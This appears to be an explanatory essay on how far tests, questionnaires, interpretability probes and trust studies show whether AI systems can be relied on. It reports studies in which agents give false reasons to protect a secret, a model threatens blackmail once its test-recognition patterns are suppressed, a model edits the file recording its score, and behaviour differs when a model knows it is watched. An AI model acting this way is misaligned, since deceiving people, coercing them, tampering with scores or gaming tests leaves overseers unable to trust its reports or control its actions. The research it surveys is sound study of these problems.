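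Failed tests are often easier to interpret than passed ones. Suppose a company is about to release a new model, but in internal tests the model doesn't reliably stay within what it is authorised to do. That conduct is reason enough to withhold trust, so the company can shelve the release without deciding whether the model wants anything or is conscious.

If a model passes a test it recognises, its makers may learn only how it behaves when observed. But if it exceeds its authority even though it recognises the test, they have little reason to expect it to behave better unobserved. Failures can also mislead, for instance if the instructions were unclear, so a company that shelves a model after a failure may be too cautious. Still, investigating a failure is easier than ruling out one that hasn't happened.

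### Better tests or a theory of the system

One response to evaluation awareness is to improve the tests. The clinic could check a random sample of real letters instead of invented ones, and give the assistant no way to know which would be checked. The checked letters would then fairly represent the unchecked ones, and an assistant that behaves differently when tested could not behave well only for the sample. The clinic would not need a view about the assistant's motives. This is a very good solution for frequent tasks in which mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice.

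Random checks work less well if a single failure would be a disaster, because the clinic can't wait for disasters to turn up in its sample. They also cover only the opportunities to misbehave that the assistant has had so far. D'Cruz's babysitter might look after a child perfectly for years and still neglect him if her friends came round, and a parent who checked only on evenings without visitors would never find out.

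Critics of relying on tests argue that predicting behaviour in a new situation requires a theory of what drives the system. No two letters are alike, so the clinic always has to decide which differences matter. If the assistant had been tested only on rainy days, the clinic could ignore that, because nothing we know about software suggests that rain affects it. But suppose one version of the assistant aims to deliver letters and another aims to have its log record that it delivered them. The two versions will behave the same way as long as delivering the letters is the only way to get a good log. If someone gives them permission to edit the log, only the second has a reason to falsify it.

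The clinic could test for this too, by giving the assistant a log it can edit, but somebody has to think of that test first, probably by asking what the assistant might be aiming at. There are too many possible situations to test them all, so testers always need some idea of where to look. They also need to estimate how often their tests go unrecognised, as the 10% figure in the example shows, and a test-sensitive system that passes every test gives them no direct evidence about this. They can study what the model writes while reasoning, or try to read its internal states, but both methods require some theory of how the model works. A newer model may also be better at recognising the same tests.

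The theory need not be about a mind in any rich sense. We can use physics to predict when a thermometer will fail without attributing desires to it, and a good account of how the assistant processes permissions might let us predict when the log will be unreliable. Saying that the assistant "aims" to have a good log may be useful shorthand for a pattern in its behaviour. We could leave open whether it feels anything when it falsifies the log.

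The critics are therefore right that a record can't support predictions by itself, but the amount of theory people need depends on how far their trust extends beyond the record. If the assistant keeps doing the same job, with the same permissions and random checks, the clinic needs little more than reason to think that nothing relevant has changed. The clinic would need to know much more before letting the assistant decide who else may read a diagnosis, especially if nobody would notice a bad decision for months.

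## What is known about the psychological traits of present AI systems?

It would help a clinic to know whether its AI assistant is discreet before letting it decide who may read a diagnosis. Researchers look for traits like this in language models by asking the models about themselves, observing their behavior, and examining their internal computations.

### Personality tests for language models

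The easiest way to measure an AI system's traits is to ask it about them. Psychologists often measure human personality with questionnaires about the "Big Five" traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and become upset). People rate how well statements such as "I worry about things" describe them, and a language model can do the same in seconds.

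Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 11 psychological questionnaires in Russian to 22 models. The models answered each questionnaire several times at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random their output is. Scores for personality traits were very stable, while scores for anxiety and depression varied more, as they do in people. Almost all the models scored as neurotic, and 17 of the 21 that completed an attachment test scored as secure in their relationships. Fedorinina and colleagues call the profiles coherent and relatively stable, but don't treat them as evidence of human-like traits. They did not check whether the models' behaviour matched their scores.

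Getting the same score repeatedly on a questionnaire is weak evidence that a model has the trait being measured. One model explained its answers by writing that it had no real self on which to base preferences, so it had chosen "a universal solution — always '1'". A model that does this will get the same score every time, whatever the questionnaire is supposed to measure.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, looked for such habits in 56 models. Their method uses statements that point in opposite directions. A worrier agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool", but someone who tends to agree with everything agrees with both. Let F be the average answer to the worried statements and R the average answer to the calm ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. The trait and the habit, which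 psychologists call response bias, are then

trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − 3.

Suppose a model averages 4.4 on the worried statements and 4.0 on the calm ones. Its trait score is 3.2, close to the middle of the scale, but its bias is 1.2, which is large. Its neuroticism score would be 4.4 on a questionnaire with only worried statements and 2.0 on one with only calm statements, so a researcher could make the model look anxious or relaxed by choosing which statements to include.

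Among about 21,000 people, those who agreed more with statements expressing worry agreed less with statements expressing calm (r = −0.82). Models that agreed more with one set also agreed more with the other (r = +0.68). Response bias accounts for a share (1 + r)/2 of the differences between respondents, which is 9% for the people and 84% for the models. Across all five traits, the share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Meyer and colleagues found the same problem in tests of risk-taking, including choices between lotteries. Some models preferred an option because of its label or position rather than its risk.

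Once we subtract the bias, the models' scores cluster near the middle of the scale on every trait. This suggests that the large share of bias isn't hiding a trait that all the models have. If every company had trained its models to be equally agreeable, for example, agreeableness couldn't explain any difference between them, but they should still score high on it after the bias is subtracted.

The bias was weaker in the more capable models, so the verdict may become less severe. On one measure it averaged 0.48 for models whose weights are public and 0.23 for proprietary ones such as GPT-5.4, compared with 0.09 for the average person. Fedorinina and colleagues, who tested some newer models, also report fairly consistent answers on a Big Five questionnaire with equal numbers of opposite statements, which simple yes-saying can't easily explain. But the models saw the whole questionnaire at once,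 and some of them wrote that they had tried to avoid contradicting themselves. Seeing the questions together may explain only part of the consistency, since Meyer and colleagues still found the bias when models could see the earlier questions.

Meyer and colleagues leave open the possibility that language models have lasting dispositions. Human questionnaires include statements such as "I like to go to parties", which make little sense for a program, and a test designed for language models might find traits that these questionnaires miss.

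### Do the answers predict anything?

A person who scores high on conscientiousness is likely to be slightly more careful than average. For language models, even this modest inference often fails. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the questionnaire answers of 12 models with their behaviour on tasks from psychology. In one task, the model decided how many cards to turn over when some of them carried penalties. In another, it gave its view on a moral dilemma, read that the user disagreed, and could then change its answer to agree with the user. Other tasks tested stereotyping and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

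Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people would suggest, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For one model, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, 82% of the links went in the expected direction. When Han and colleagues also told models to take on an agreeable personality, the models described themselves as much more agreeable but gave in to users hardly any more often. So if the clinic's instructions tell the assistant to be "warm and discreet", it may describe itself that way without keeping more secrets.

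These results could be unfair to the models, because broad traits predict human behaviour poorly too. In people, the correlation between a trait and a particular action rarely exceeds 0.20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, some of the same researchers therefore asked 11 models narrower questions about their intentions and attitudes in a particular task, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). When the models then did the task in the same conversation, their answers predicted their behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions do, with an average correlation of 0.40 on three of the four tasks. The most predictive Big Five trait had a correlation of only 0.07.

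On the fourth task, which measured stereotyping, the correlation was −0.59. Models that more strongly stated an intention to avoid stereotypes tended to make more stereotyped choices. Such an answer would badly mislead anyone who took it at face value, but someone who knew the relationship was reversed could still use it, as Bertha's listeners could use her false beliefs about animals.

The researchers then put the questions and the task in separate conversations. The correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty about confidence, but from 0.47 to about zero for giving in to users. Only two of the 11 models still showed a clearly positive link across the tasks as a whole. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the difference to priming. A model that has just answered questions about a policy tends to follow it, so the questions partly produce the behaviour they seem to predict. If the clinic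 asks its assistant whether it will keep a diagnosis private, the question may remind the assistant to do so. The clinic could use such reminders, but it would learn little about what the assistant does when nobody has asked.

The four studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A model can give the same answers each time it takes the same questionnaire, give different answers when the statements are reverse-worded, and behave in a card game in a way unrelated to its answers. It can also state an intention and act on it soon afterwards in the same conversation. In Doris's terms, this is some evidence of local traits and very little evidence of global ones. Some of these local traits are narrower than any Doris described in people, because they last only as long as a particular text remains in the model's context.

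### Agents that can't give their real reason

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) tested discretion more directly than card games do, in a simulated office where AI agents divided up work for the employees they represented. Two employees, Alice and Carol, had told colleagues in private messages that they avoided Bob because he had harassed them. One of the two had to work with him. Their agents could read these messages, and another agent kept asking them for concrete reasons for refusing the task with Bob.

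An agent in this position could reveal the secret, refuse to explain, give up and accept the task, or invent a reason. The main version of the test used 140 agents from seven models with public weights. Of these, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Although nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, 107 of the 135 gave a false reason or presented a true but minor consideration as the real one. For example, an agent might claim that Alice was especially well suited to the other task, even though it had read a message in which she said she was unprepared for it.

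Whether the agents kept the secret depended heavily on their instructions. With no instruction about confidentiality, 71% revealed that their employee wanted to avoid Bob. That fell to 29% with a general instruction not to reveal private matters, and to 1% with a strong and specific one. The agents in each pair influenced each other, so these are not 140 independent observations, but the difference between 71% and 1% is too large to dismiss. It suggests that the clinic would learn more about its assistant's discretion by reading its instructions than by asking whether it has a discreet character.

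Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read this text, or have another program read it, to catch misconduct early. Taraz and colleagues found that agents often mentioned the evidence against a claim in their reasoning and then concluded that the claim wasn't really false. A careful reader could catch such an agent even if it never wrote that it planned to lie, because its reasoning includes the contradicting evidence.

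But written reasoning, like people's explanations of their own choices, may not match what led to an action, so Taraz and colleagues treat it as supporting evidence and judge deception by what the agents told one another. The makers of the two closed models they tested don't release the raw reasoning. Developers also can't assume that this kind of evidence will get better as models improve. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, meaning that it was harder to detect misconduct by reading it.

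### Finding a representation and changing it

Researchers can also look for information that a model never writes down. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and changes them through many layers until the last list determines the next word. A probe is a simple formula for telling from one of these lists whether the model is representing some piece of information, such as the country a question is about. To build a probe for China, researchers can give the model many prompts that hint at China in different ways, average the lists it produces, and subtract the average for prompts about other things. If a new list points strongly in the resulting direction, the model is probably representing China.

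A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Researchers therefore test a representation by changing it and checking whether the model's output changes as they predicted.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. For each word a model knows, they looked for the internal pattern that makes it more likely to write that word, either now or later. If h is the list of numbers at one layer and h_final the list at the last layer, their method calculates

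J = the average of ∂h_final/∂h,

which measures how much a small change at the earlier layer changes the final one. They averaged over a thousand texts, so that the method would find what a model is generally able to put into words and not only what it is about to write in one text.

In one test, a model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the pattern for it was active inside the model. When researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in two models and 54% of the time in a smaller one.

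They also tested how much of what a conventional probe detects affects the answers. They split each probe into a part made up of word patterns, which usually explained 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the word-pattern part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The latter figure fell to 6% when they held the word patterns fixed. So most of what the probes detected had little effect on the answers to these questions.

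Gurnee and colleagues compare these patterns to the global workspace in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared system that many other processes in the brain can use. The researchers claim only that the patterns play a similar role in reporting and reasoning, and take no position on whether the models have experiences. The patterns make up less than a tenth of the activity in a model, so even an accurate report of them would leave out most of that activity.

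The researchers work for the company that makes the models, which is a reason to want outside scrutiny. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces invited responses from experts, including two neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory. Those two, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), mention in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the work was still changing while they discussed it with one of the researchers, partly because of their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on an open model and concludes that the results do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

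### What inspection adds to watching

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes how the method can help with safety. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It never resorted to blackmail, but patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active while it read the emails. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising the test, and the researchers could not have discovered this from its clean results alone.

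Inspection seems unlikely to make behavioural tests unnecessary, because researchers learn what an internal pattern means from what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues identify patterns by the words those patterns tend to produce, and count a swap as a success only if the output changes as predicted. Danaher similarly points out that neuroscientists need people's reports to interpret brain scans. Researchers can use inspection to decide which behaviour to test next, as they did with the email assistant, but they still have to run the test.

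The labels can also suggest more than the evidence supports. In another case that Anthropic describes, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file that recorded its score. As it typed the false values, the pattern for "manipulation" was active. This could mean that the model represented its action as dishonest. But programmers also talk about manipulating data when they do nothing wrong, so the label alone doesn't show that it did, and the edited file is much clearer evidence of misconduct.

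### When does a representation count as a belief?

In 2024, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for deciding whether something inside a language model represents its beliefs. The representation should be accurate, at least about things the model is in a position to know. It should be coherent, so that it doesn't mark both a statement and its denial as true. It should work the same way across subjects. And the model should use it to produce its output.

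The swap from "spider" to "ant" is good evidence that the model uses these patterns. But a pattern for a word is not enough for a belief, because a person can think of spiders without believing anything about them. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the pattern for "orange" became active, though the model was presumably not representing the painting as an orange. To identify a belief, researchers would have to find what distinguishes treating an idea as true from only having it in mind.

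Another experiment shows how hard it can be to say what a model believes. The researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the passage's language as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence.

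The model's answers suggest that it believed the passage was in French, but its writing suggests that it didn't. Similarly, a person may sincerely say that the kitchen bin is in its new place but keep throwing rubbish where it used to be. We can describe this person accurately by saying which actions follow the new information and which follow the old habit, without deciding what he really believes. The same approach works for the clinic. If its assistant can state that a letter is confidential but the part that fills in addresses doesn't use this information, the clinic needs to know that, whether or not the assistant "believes" the letter is confidential.

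### Training a model to report what it knows

A model may have knowledge that the people questioning it can't check. Researchers call the problem of getting the model to report this knowledge honestly "eliciting latent knowledge". Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that rewarding correct answers during training, one natural solution, can't guarantee honesty. They count an answer as honest if it is the one the system itself considers most probable.

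Suppose the clinic trains its assistant to say whether a letter contains anything confidential. A nurse checks each answer, and during training she is always right. Afterwards the assistant also handles letters in Polish, which the nurse often misreads. An honest assistant would report its own best judgement of a Polish letter. An assistant that had learned to predict what the nurse would say would repeat her mistakes, even when it could judge the letter correctly. Both would have had perfect scores in training, so the clinic can't tell from the scores which one it has.

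The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The training responds only to what the system does, not to how it works inside.
- The training method doesn't favour one system over another if both perform optimally in training.
- The person or program that judges the answers makes no mistakes in training but makes some in other situations.
- The system and its trainers describe the world in terms of the same variables.

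The proof shows that such training may produce a system that predicts its judge, but not that it will, since a training method could happen to favour honest systems. But if the judge makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally will predict the judge instead of reporting its own view, because honesty would lower its score.

Dropping the last assumption probably wouldn't help. If the assistant sorted letters into categories that no human uses, it would be harder even to say what an honest answer about confidentiality was. Dropping the first assumption is more promising. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could use information about a system's internal workings as feedback. A probe might reveal that the assistant represents a Polish letter as confidential while telling the nurse that it isn't. But the clinic would need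 reason to trust the probe on Polish letters too, and if nobody there reads Polish, the clinic has no correct answers to check it against.

Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted, and most of the improvement disappeared when they suppressed the patterns for words such as "honest" and "integrity". This gives some grounds for hope, because in this case what the model could say and what it did had a common cause. In the experiments with agreeable personalities, the models' descriptions of themselves changed but their behaviour hardly did. Gurnee and colleagues' result doesn't show, however, that the model would be honest about a fact that no trainer could check.

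### "Deception" as a label and as a finding

In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues objected to much of the language in this field. They argued that researchers describe a behaviour with a mental word such as "scheming" and then treat that description as a finding. They compared this with the 1970s, when researchers who taught sign language to apes read too much into the animals' behaviour.

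The objection has some force against the word "deception". Taraz and colleagues say that an agent attempts to deceive if it systematically tries to cause a false belief, and they explicitly leave out intent. On this definition, 107 agents deceived others. A reader who knows only that number may assume that each agent knew the truth and was determined to hide it. The experiment establishes that the agents gave false or misleading reasons, in a pattern that served their employees' wishes. It leaves open whether they meant to mislead anyone, which is harder to determine because the agents habitually argued themselves out of the contrary evidence.

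Defenders of mental vocabulary can reply that it helps us predict behaviour. If we describe an agent as wanting to keep Alice away from Bob, we can predict that it will object to the task, look for excuses and perhaps offer Carol's agent a favour in return. A description of the agent's billions of internal numbers would not help us predict this.

Mental words are worth using for AI systems where they predict behaviour well, but we shouldn't assume that they all do. A model's agreeableness score on questionnaires hardly predicts whether it will give in to a user. Its stated attitude to honesty predicts fairly well how closely its confidence will match its accuracy, even in another conversation. Even a word that predicts well may predict less than it would for a person. If a patient learned that the man at the clinic's desk had lied to protect a colleague's secret, she might expect him to feel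 guilty, or to remember the lie and keep to it next week. She has no such grounds for expecting either from an AI agent. So if the clinic calls its AI assistant discreet, it should say what it means, for example how often the assistant reveals a diagnosis when a stranger keeps asking and nobody has told it to keep quiet.

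## Does people's trust in AI depend on the mind they think it has?

Most patients who use a clinic's AI assistant will never see how it performed in testing. They form an impression of it from how it writes, and may conclude that it thinks, feels or cares. Psychologists have studied whether such impressions affect people's trust in AI systems, but their studies don't show how people should trust them. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, suggest that users might trust a chatbot less if its makers were open about its error rates, although such openness is part of what makes an AI system deserve trust.

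### Thinking that it thinks, and thinking that it feels

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 adults in the United States to rate from 1 to 100 whether ChatGPT had conscious experiences and how capable it was of 20 mental states. Half of these states concerned intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and half concerned experience, such as happiness and guilt. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. About 43% of participants gave the lowest possible score for consciousness.

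The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice really came from people who had taken the test earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy. The advice was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants were. When it contradicted them, they switched 58% of the time, and their scores did not improve.

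In one study, people who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent followed its advice more often. Among people who thought it equally intelligent, those who thought it more able to feel tended to follow its advice less. The correlation between how conscious people thought it was and how often they followed its advice was −0.10. This is too weak to show that believing an AI is conscious makes people cautious, but there was strong evidence against a positive correlation. The researchers suggest that people take knowledge and memory as signs of accuracy, and may expect an emotional AI to be volatile or biased.

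Participants who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general (r = 0.25), but they followed its advice no more often. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. Asking patients whether they trust a clinic's AI assistant may therefore reveal little about whether they will follow its recommendations.

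Correlations also don't show what causes what. Believing that ChatGPT is intelligent may lead people to take its advice, but relying on it may also lead people to think it intelligent. Something else could explain both. For instance, people who often used companion apps such as Replika thought ChatGPT more conscious and took less of its advice, and they may differ from other people in many ways. The task matters too. A capacity for guilt doesn't help with estimating the population of Colombia, but Colombatto and colleagues point out that emotions might matter more to someone who wanted advice about a relationship.

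### Changing how a chatbot behaves

Experiments can test causes more directly. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied a chatbot's behaviour and measured how people's ratings of it changed. They collected more than 2,000 interactions from 115 people, mostly young adults. For about half of these people, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence. For the rest, they varied its cognitive empathy (understanding what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Participants talked to the chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships, and rated it on seven-point scales.

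| Quality raised from minimal to maximal | Change in trust | Change in human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.3 | No significant change |
| Warmth | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Affective empathy | No significant change | +0.5 |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, but didn't make the chatbot seem more human. Affective empathy made it seem more human without making people trust it more. People also found the chatbot more human-like when they discussed relationships or healthy living than when they discussed biology or history, but they trusted it about equally in both cases.

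The result for cognitive empathy is harder to interpret. Instructing the chatbot to show more of it raised ratings of the chatbot's competence by 0.8 points, but ratings of its cognitive empathy by only 0.3. People may have trusted these versions more because the replies were more useful, whether or not the chatbot seemed to understand the user. The study measured only what people said about trust. Each participant also rated nine versions of the chatbot, which may have drawn their attention to the differences between versions.

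Competence may also matter less for other systems. Everett and colleagues mention a comparison of 20 AI systems that has not yet been peer-reviewed. In it, performance was the stronger indicator of trust in Google Maps, while morality was the stronger indicator for autonomous killer drones. A patient may care more about an AI assistant's apparent motives when it decides who sees her diagnosis than when it gives her the clinic's opening hours.

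### Changing what people believe about it

Researchers can also change people's beliefs about an AI system without changing the system. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed people one of three short videos about language models, or no video. One presented the models as machines and explained how they produce text. Another presented them as tools and explained what they are good for. The third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own.

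In the first study, 470 people rated language models on 40 mental capacities, from 1 to 7. The average was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings of cognitive and emotional capacities each rose by about half a point, but ratings of bodily capacities did not change. The companion video did not increase people's trust in the models' output, which they rated at 4.3 after watching it, compared with 4.8 after the tool video.

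Nine months later, the researchers found the same effect on beliefs in a new sample of 604 people, and also tested reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a reply to each from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One reply said people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and then that diving there was completely banned.

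Participants gave the same answer as Theta 77% of the time after the companion video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 76% after no video. These differences are small enough to be chance. The companion video led people to attribute more of a mind to language models without noticeably changing how much they relied on Theta. But it moved their beliefs by only about a third of a point, and the questions had low stakes. Someone who becomes convinced over months that a chatbot loves her might rely on it quite differently.

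People in all groups agreed with Theta less often when it contradicted itself (62% of the time) than when it was consistent (85%), but the gap was wider after the machine video (57% compared with 87%). Thinking about how a language model works may have made people more alert to contradictions. It's less clear that they could detect consistent falsehoods, since overall they agreed with Theta slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right. They may have done so because the questions targeted common misconceptions.

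### The same words from a machine

In 2024, Yin and colleagues compared supportive replies written by people and by AI, and varied what they told recipients about who had written them. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that recipients in this study generally found the AI replies more supportive and responsive, but felt more heard when they believed a person had replied. When recipients were told truthfully who had written the reply, these effects roughly cancelled out, and they felt equally heard by humans and AI.

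*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes another experiment, in which an AI wrote all the replies but labels randomly attributed them to a human or an AI. People rated the replies as more empathetic when they were labeled as human. So people can value the same reply less if they think an AI wrote it. Participants also found a supposedly human reply less empathetic if they suspected that an AI had edited it, though a reply that seemed cold might have made them suspicious.

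*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* also found that people prefer human empathy when they can choose. Someone might think a chatbot writes better condolences than her brother and still want to hear from him.

Labels also affect how people judge medical advice. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* compared ratings from about 1,050 people who saw advice labelled "human", "AI" or "human + AI". People rated advice labelled "human" as more empathic and more reliable than advice labelled "AI", and they rated "human + AI" advice no higher than "AI" advice. Both effects were small. A randomly chosen reader of the "human" advice would give a higher empathy rating than a randomly chosen reader of the "AI" advice only about 58% of the time. The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

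### Reassuring explanations and emotional cues

Páez, in *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, asks whether engineers should encourage people to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to robots to gain their trust. He thinks the evidence is too weak to show that people really attribute these states to robots, or that they trust robots more when they do. He cites a 2011 meta-analysis in which a robot's performance influenced trust most. The newer studies of language models show that many people attribute at least some mental capacities to them, but also suggest that competence matters most for trust.

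Páez's main worry is that people will come to trust AI systems because of explanations that don't reflect how the systems work. Some systems explain their decisions by giving the reasons a person might have had for acting the same way, whether or not those reasons match the process inside the system. Suppose a clinic's AI assistant fails to forward a patient's letter because the file is too large, but says it was worried about her privacy. She may feel reassured, and then upload another large file. Páez would say that the explanation increases her subjective trust without supporting objective trust, which depends on understanding how the system makes decisions. He thinks the amount of opacity people should accept depends on how useful a robot is and how much harm it could do, so not every robot must be transparent.

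In *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, Masotti makes a similar argument about compassion and guilt. If your car breaks down on a deserted road, you will probably trust a stranger who sounds concerned more than one who offers help in a monotone. If a friend apologises for gossiping but shows no guilt, you may doubt that she will stop. These cues are useful because people who show such emotions usually feel them and act on them. Masotti argues that a chatbot can produce the same cues without the emotions or the motives, so people who respond to them as usual will trust it when they shouldn't.

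Some numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose that 80% of strangers who would really help you sound concerned, and that 20% of those who wouldn't help also do. If you begin by thinking a stranger is 50% likely to help, hearing concern in his voice should raise that to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

Now suppose a company has trained its chatbot to sound concerned in 99% of conversations, whether or not it can help. If you start out 50% confident that it can help, hearing it sound concerned should leave you at 50%. This is true even if the chatbot has feelings, as long as it would sound just as concerned when it can't help.

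Masotti's assessment of the cues is right, but the evidence for his prediction that they will mislead people is mixed. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, warmth raised trust a little and affective empathy didn't raise it. But the conversations were short, and most were about subjects that didn't call for comfort. Masotti's example, by contrast, is Alan, who tells a chatbot about his mental health struggles and believes its promise to be there whenever he needs it, even though the company that owns it could shut it down next month.

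One remedy is to remind users regularly that their companion has no feelings. Masotti doubts this would work well, because people are polite to computers even when they deny that computers have feelings. He also cites a study in which a robot's developer showed children how it worked, but within minutes they were treating it as a playmate again. Chen and colleagues' machine video worked somewhat better with adults, but only in making them warier of contradictions.

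Another remedy is to design chatbots that express concern only when they will provide support. Expressions of concern would then be evidence of support again, even if the chatbot felt nothing. Masotti objects that emotional expressions mean different things in different cultures, and that the owner could still change or withdraw the chatbot. The second problem is more serious for Alan, since no design can guarantee support that depends on the company staying in business.

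### Is it a mistake to value the words less?

Suppose the patient writes to the clinic late at night to say she is frightened. She receives a kind reply, signed "the clinic team", which says everyone is thinking of her and suggests three questions to ask her doctor. In the morning she learns that the assistant wrote it and that nobody at the clinic has read her message.

As with other assumed traits, how much the discovery should matter depends on what she was relying on. If the reply comforted her because she thought someone had read her message and cared, she has lost a good reason to be comforted, but the reply's three questions are as useful as before. In the study of medical advice, labels affected ratings of empathy but not of how easy the advice was to understand, which suggests that people make a similar distinction to some extent.

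The lower ratings for reliability are harder to judge. A reader who can't check medical advice has to consider its source, so she may reasonably trust the same sentence less when it comes from a less accurate one. But if the program is at least as accurate as a doctor and she has good evidence of this, rating its advice lower is a mistake. We can't tell from the ratings alone which readers had good reasons and which simply disliked AI.

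The patient may also resent the signature because the clinic misled her about who wrote the reply. Her complaint would be just as fair if the clinic had hired a stranger to write it. Most of the label experiments compare people who believed different things about a message, so they can't separate the effect of discovering that the feelings were missing from the effect of discovering that one was misled.

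She can still find the reply soothing, just as she can enjoy a sad song even if the singer was cheerful while recording it. But she would be wrong to keep assuming from the reply's kindness that someone at the clinic will notice if her letter goes missing.
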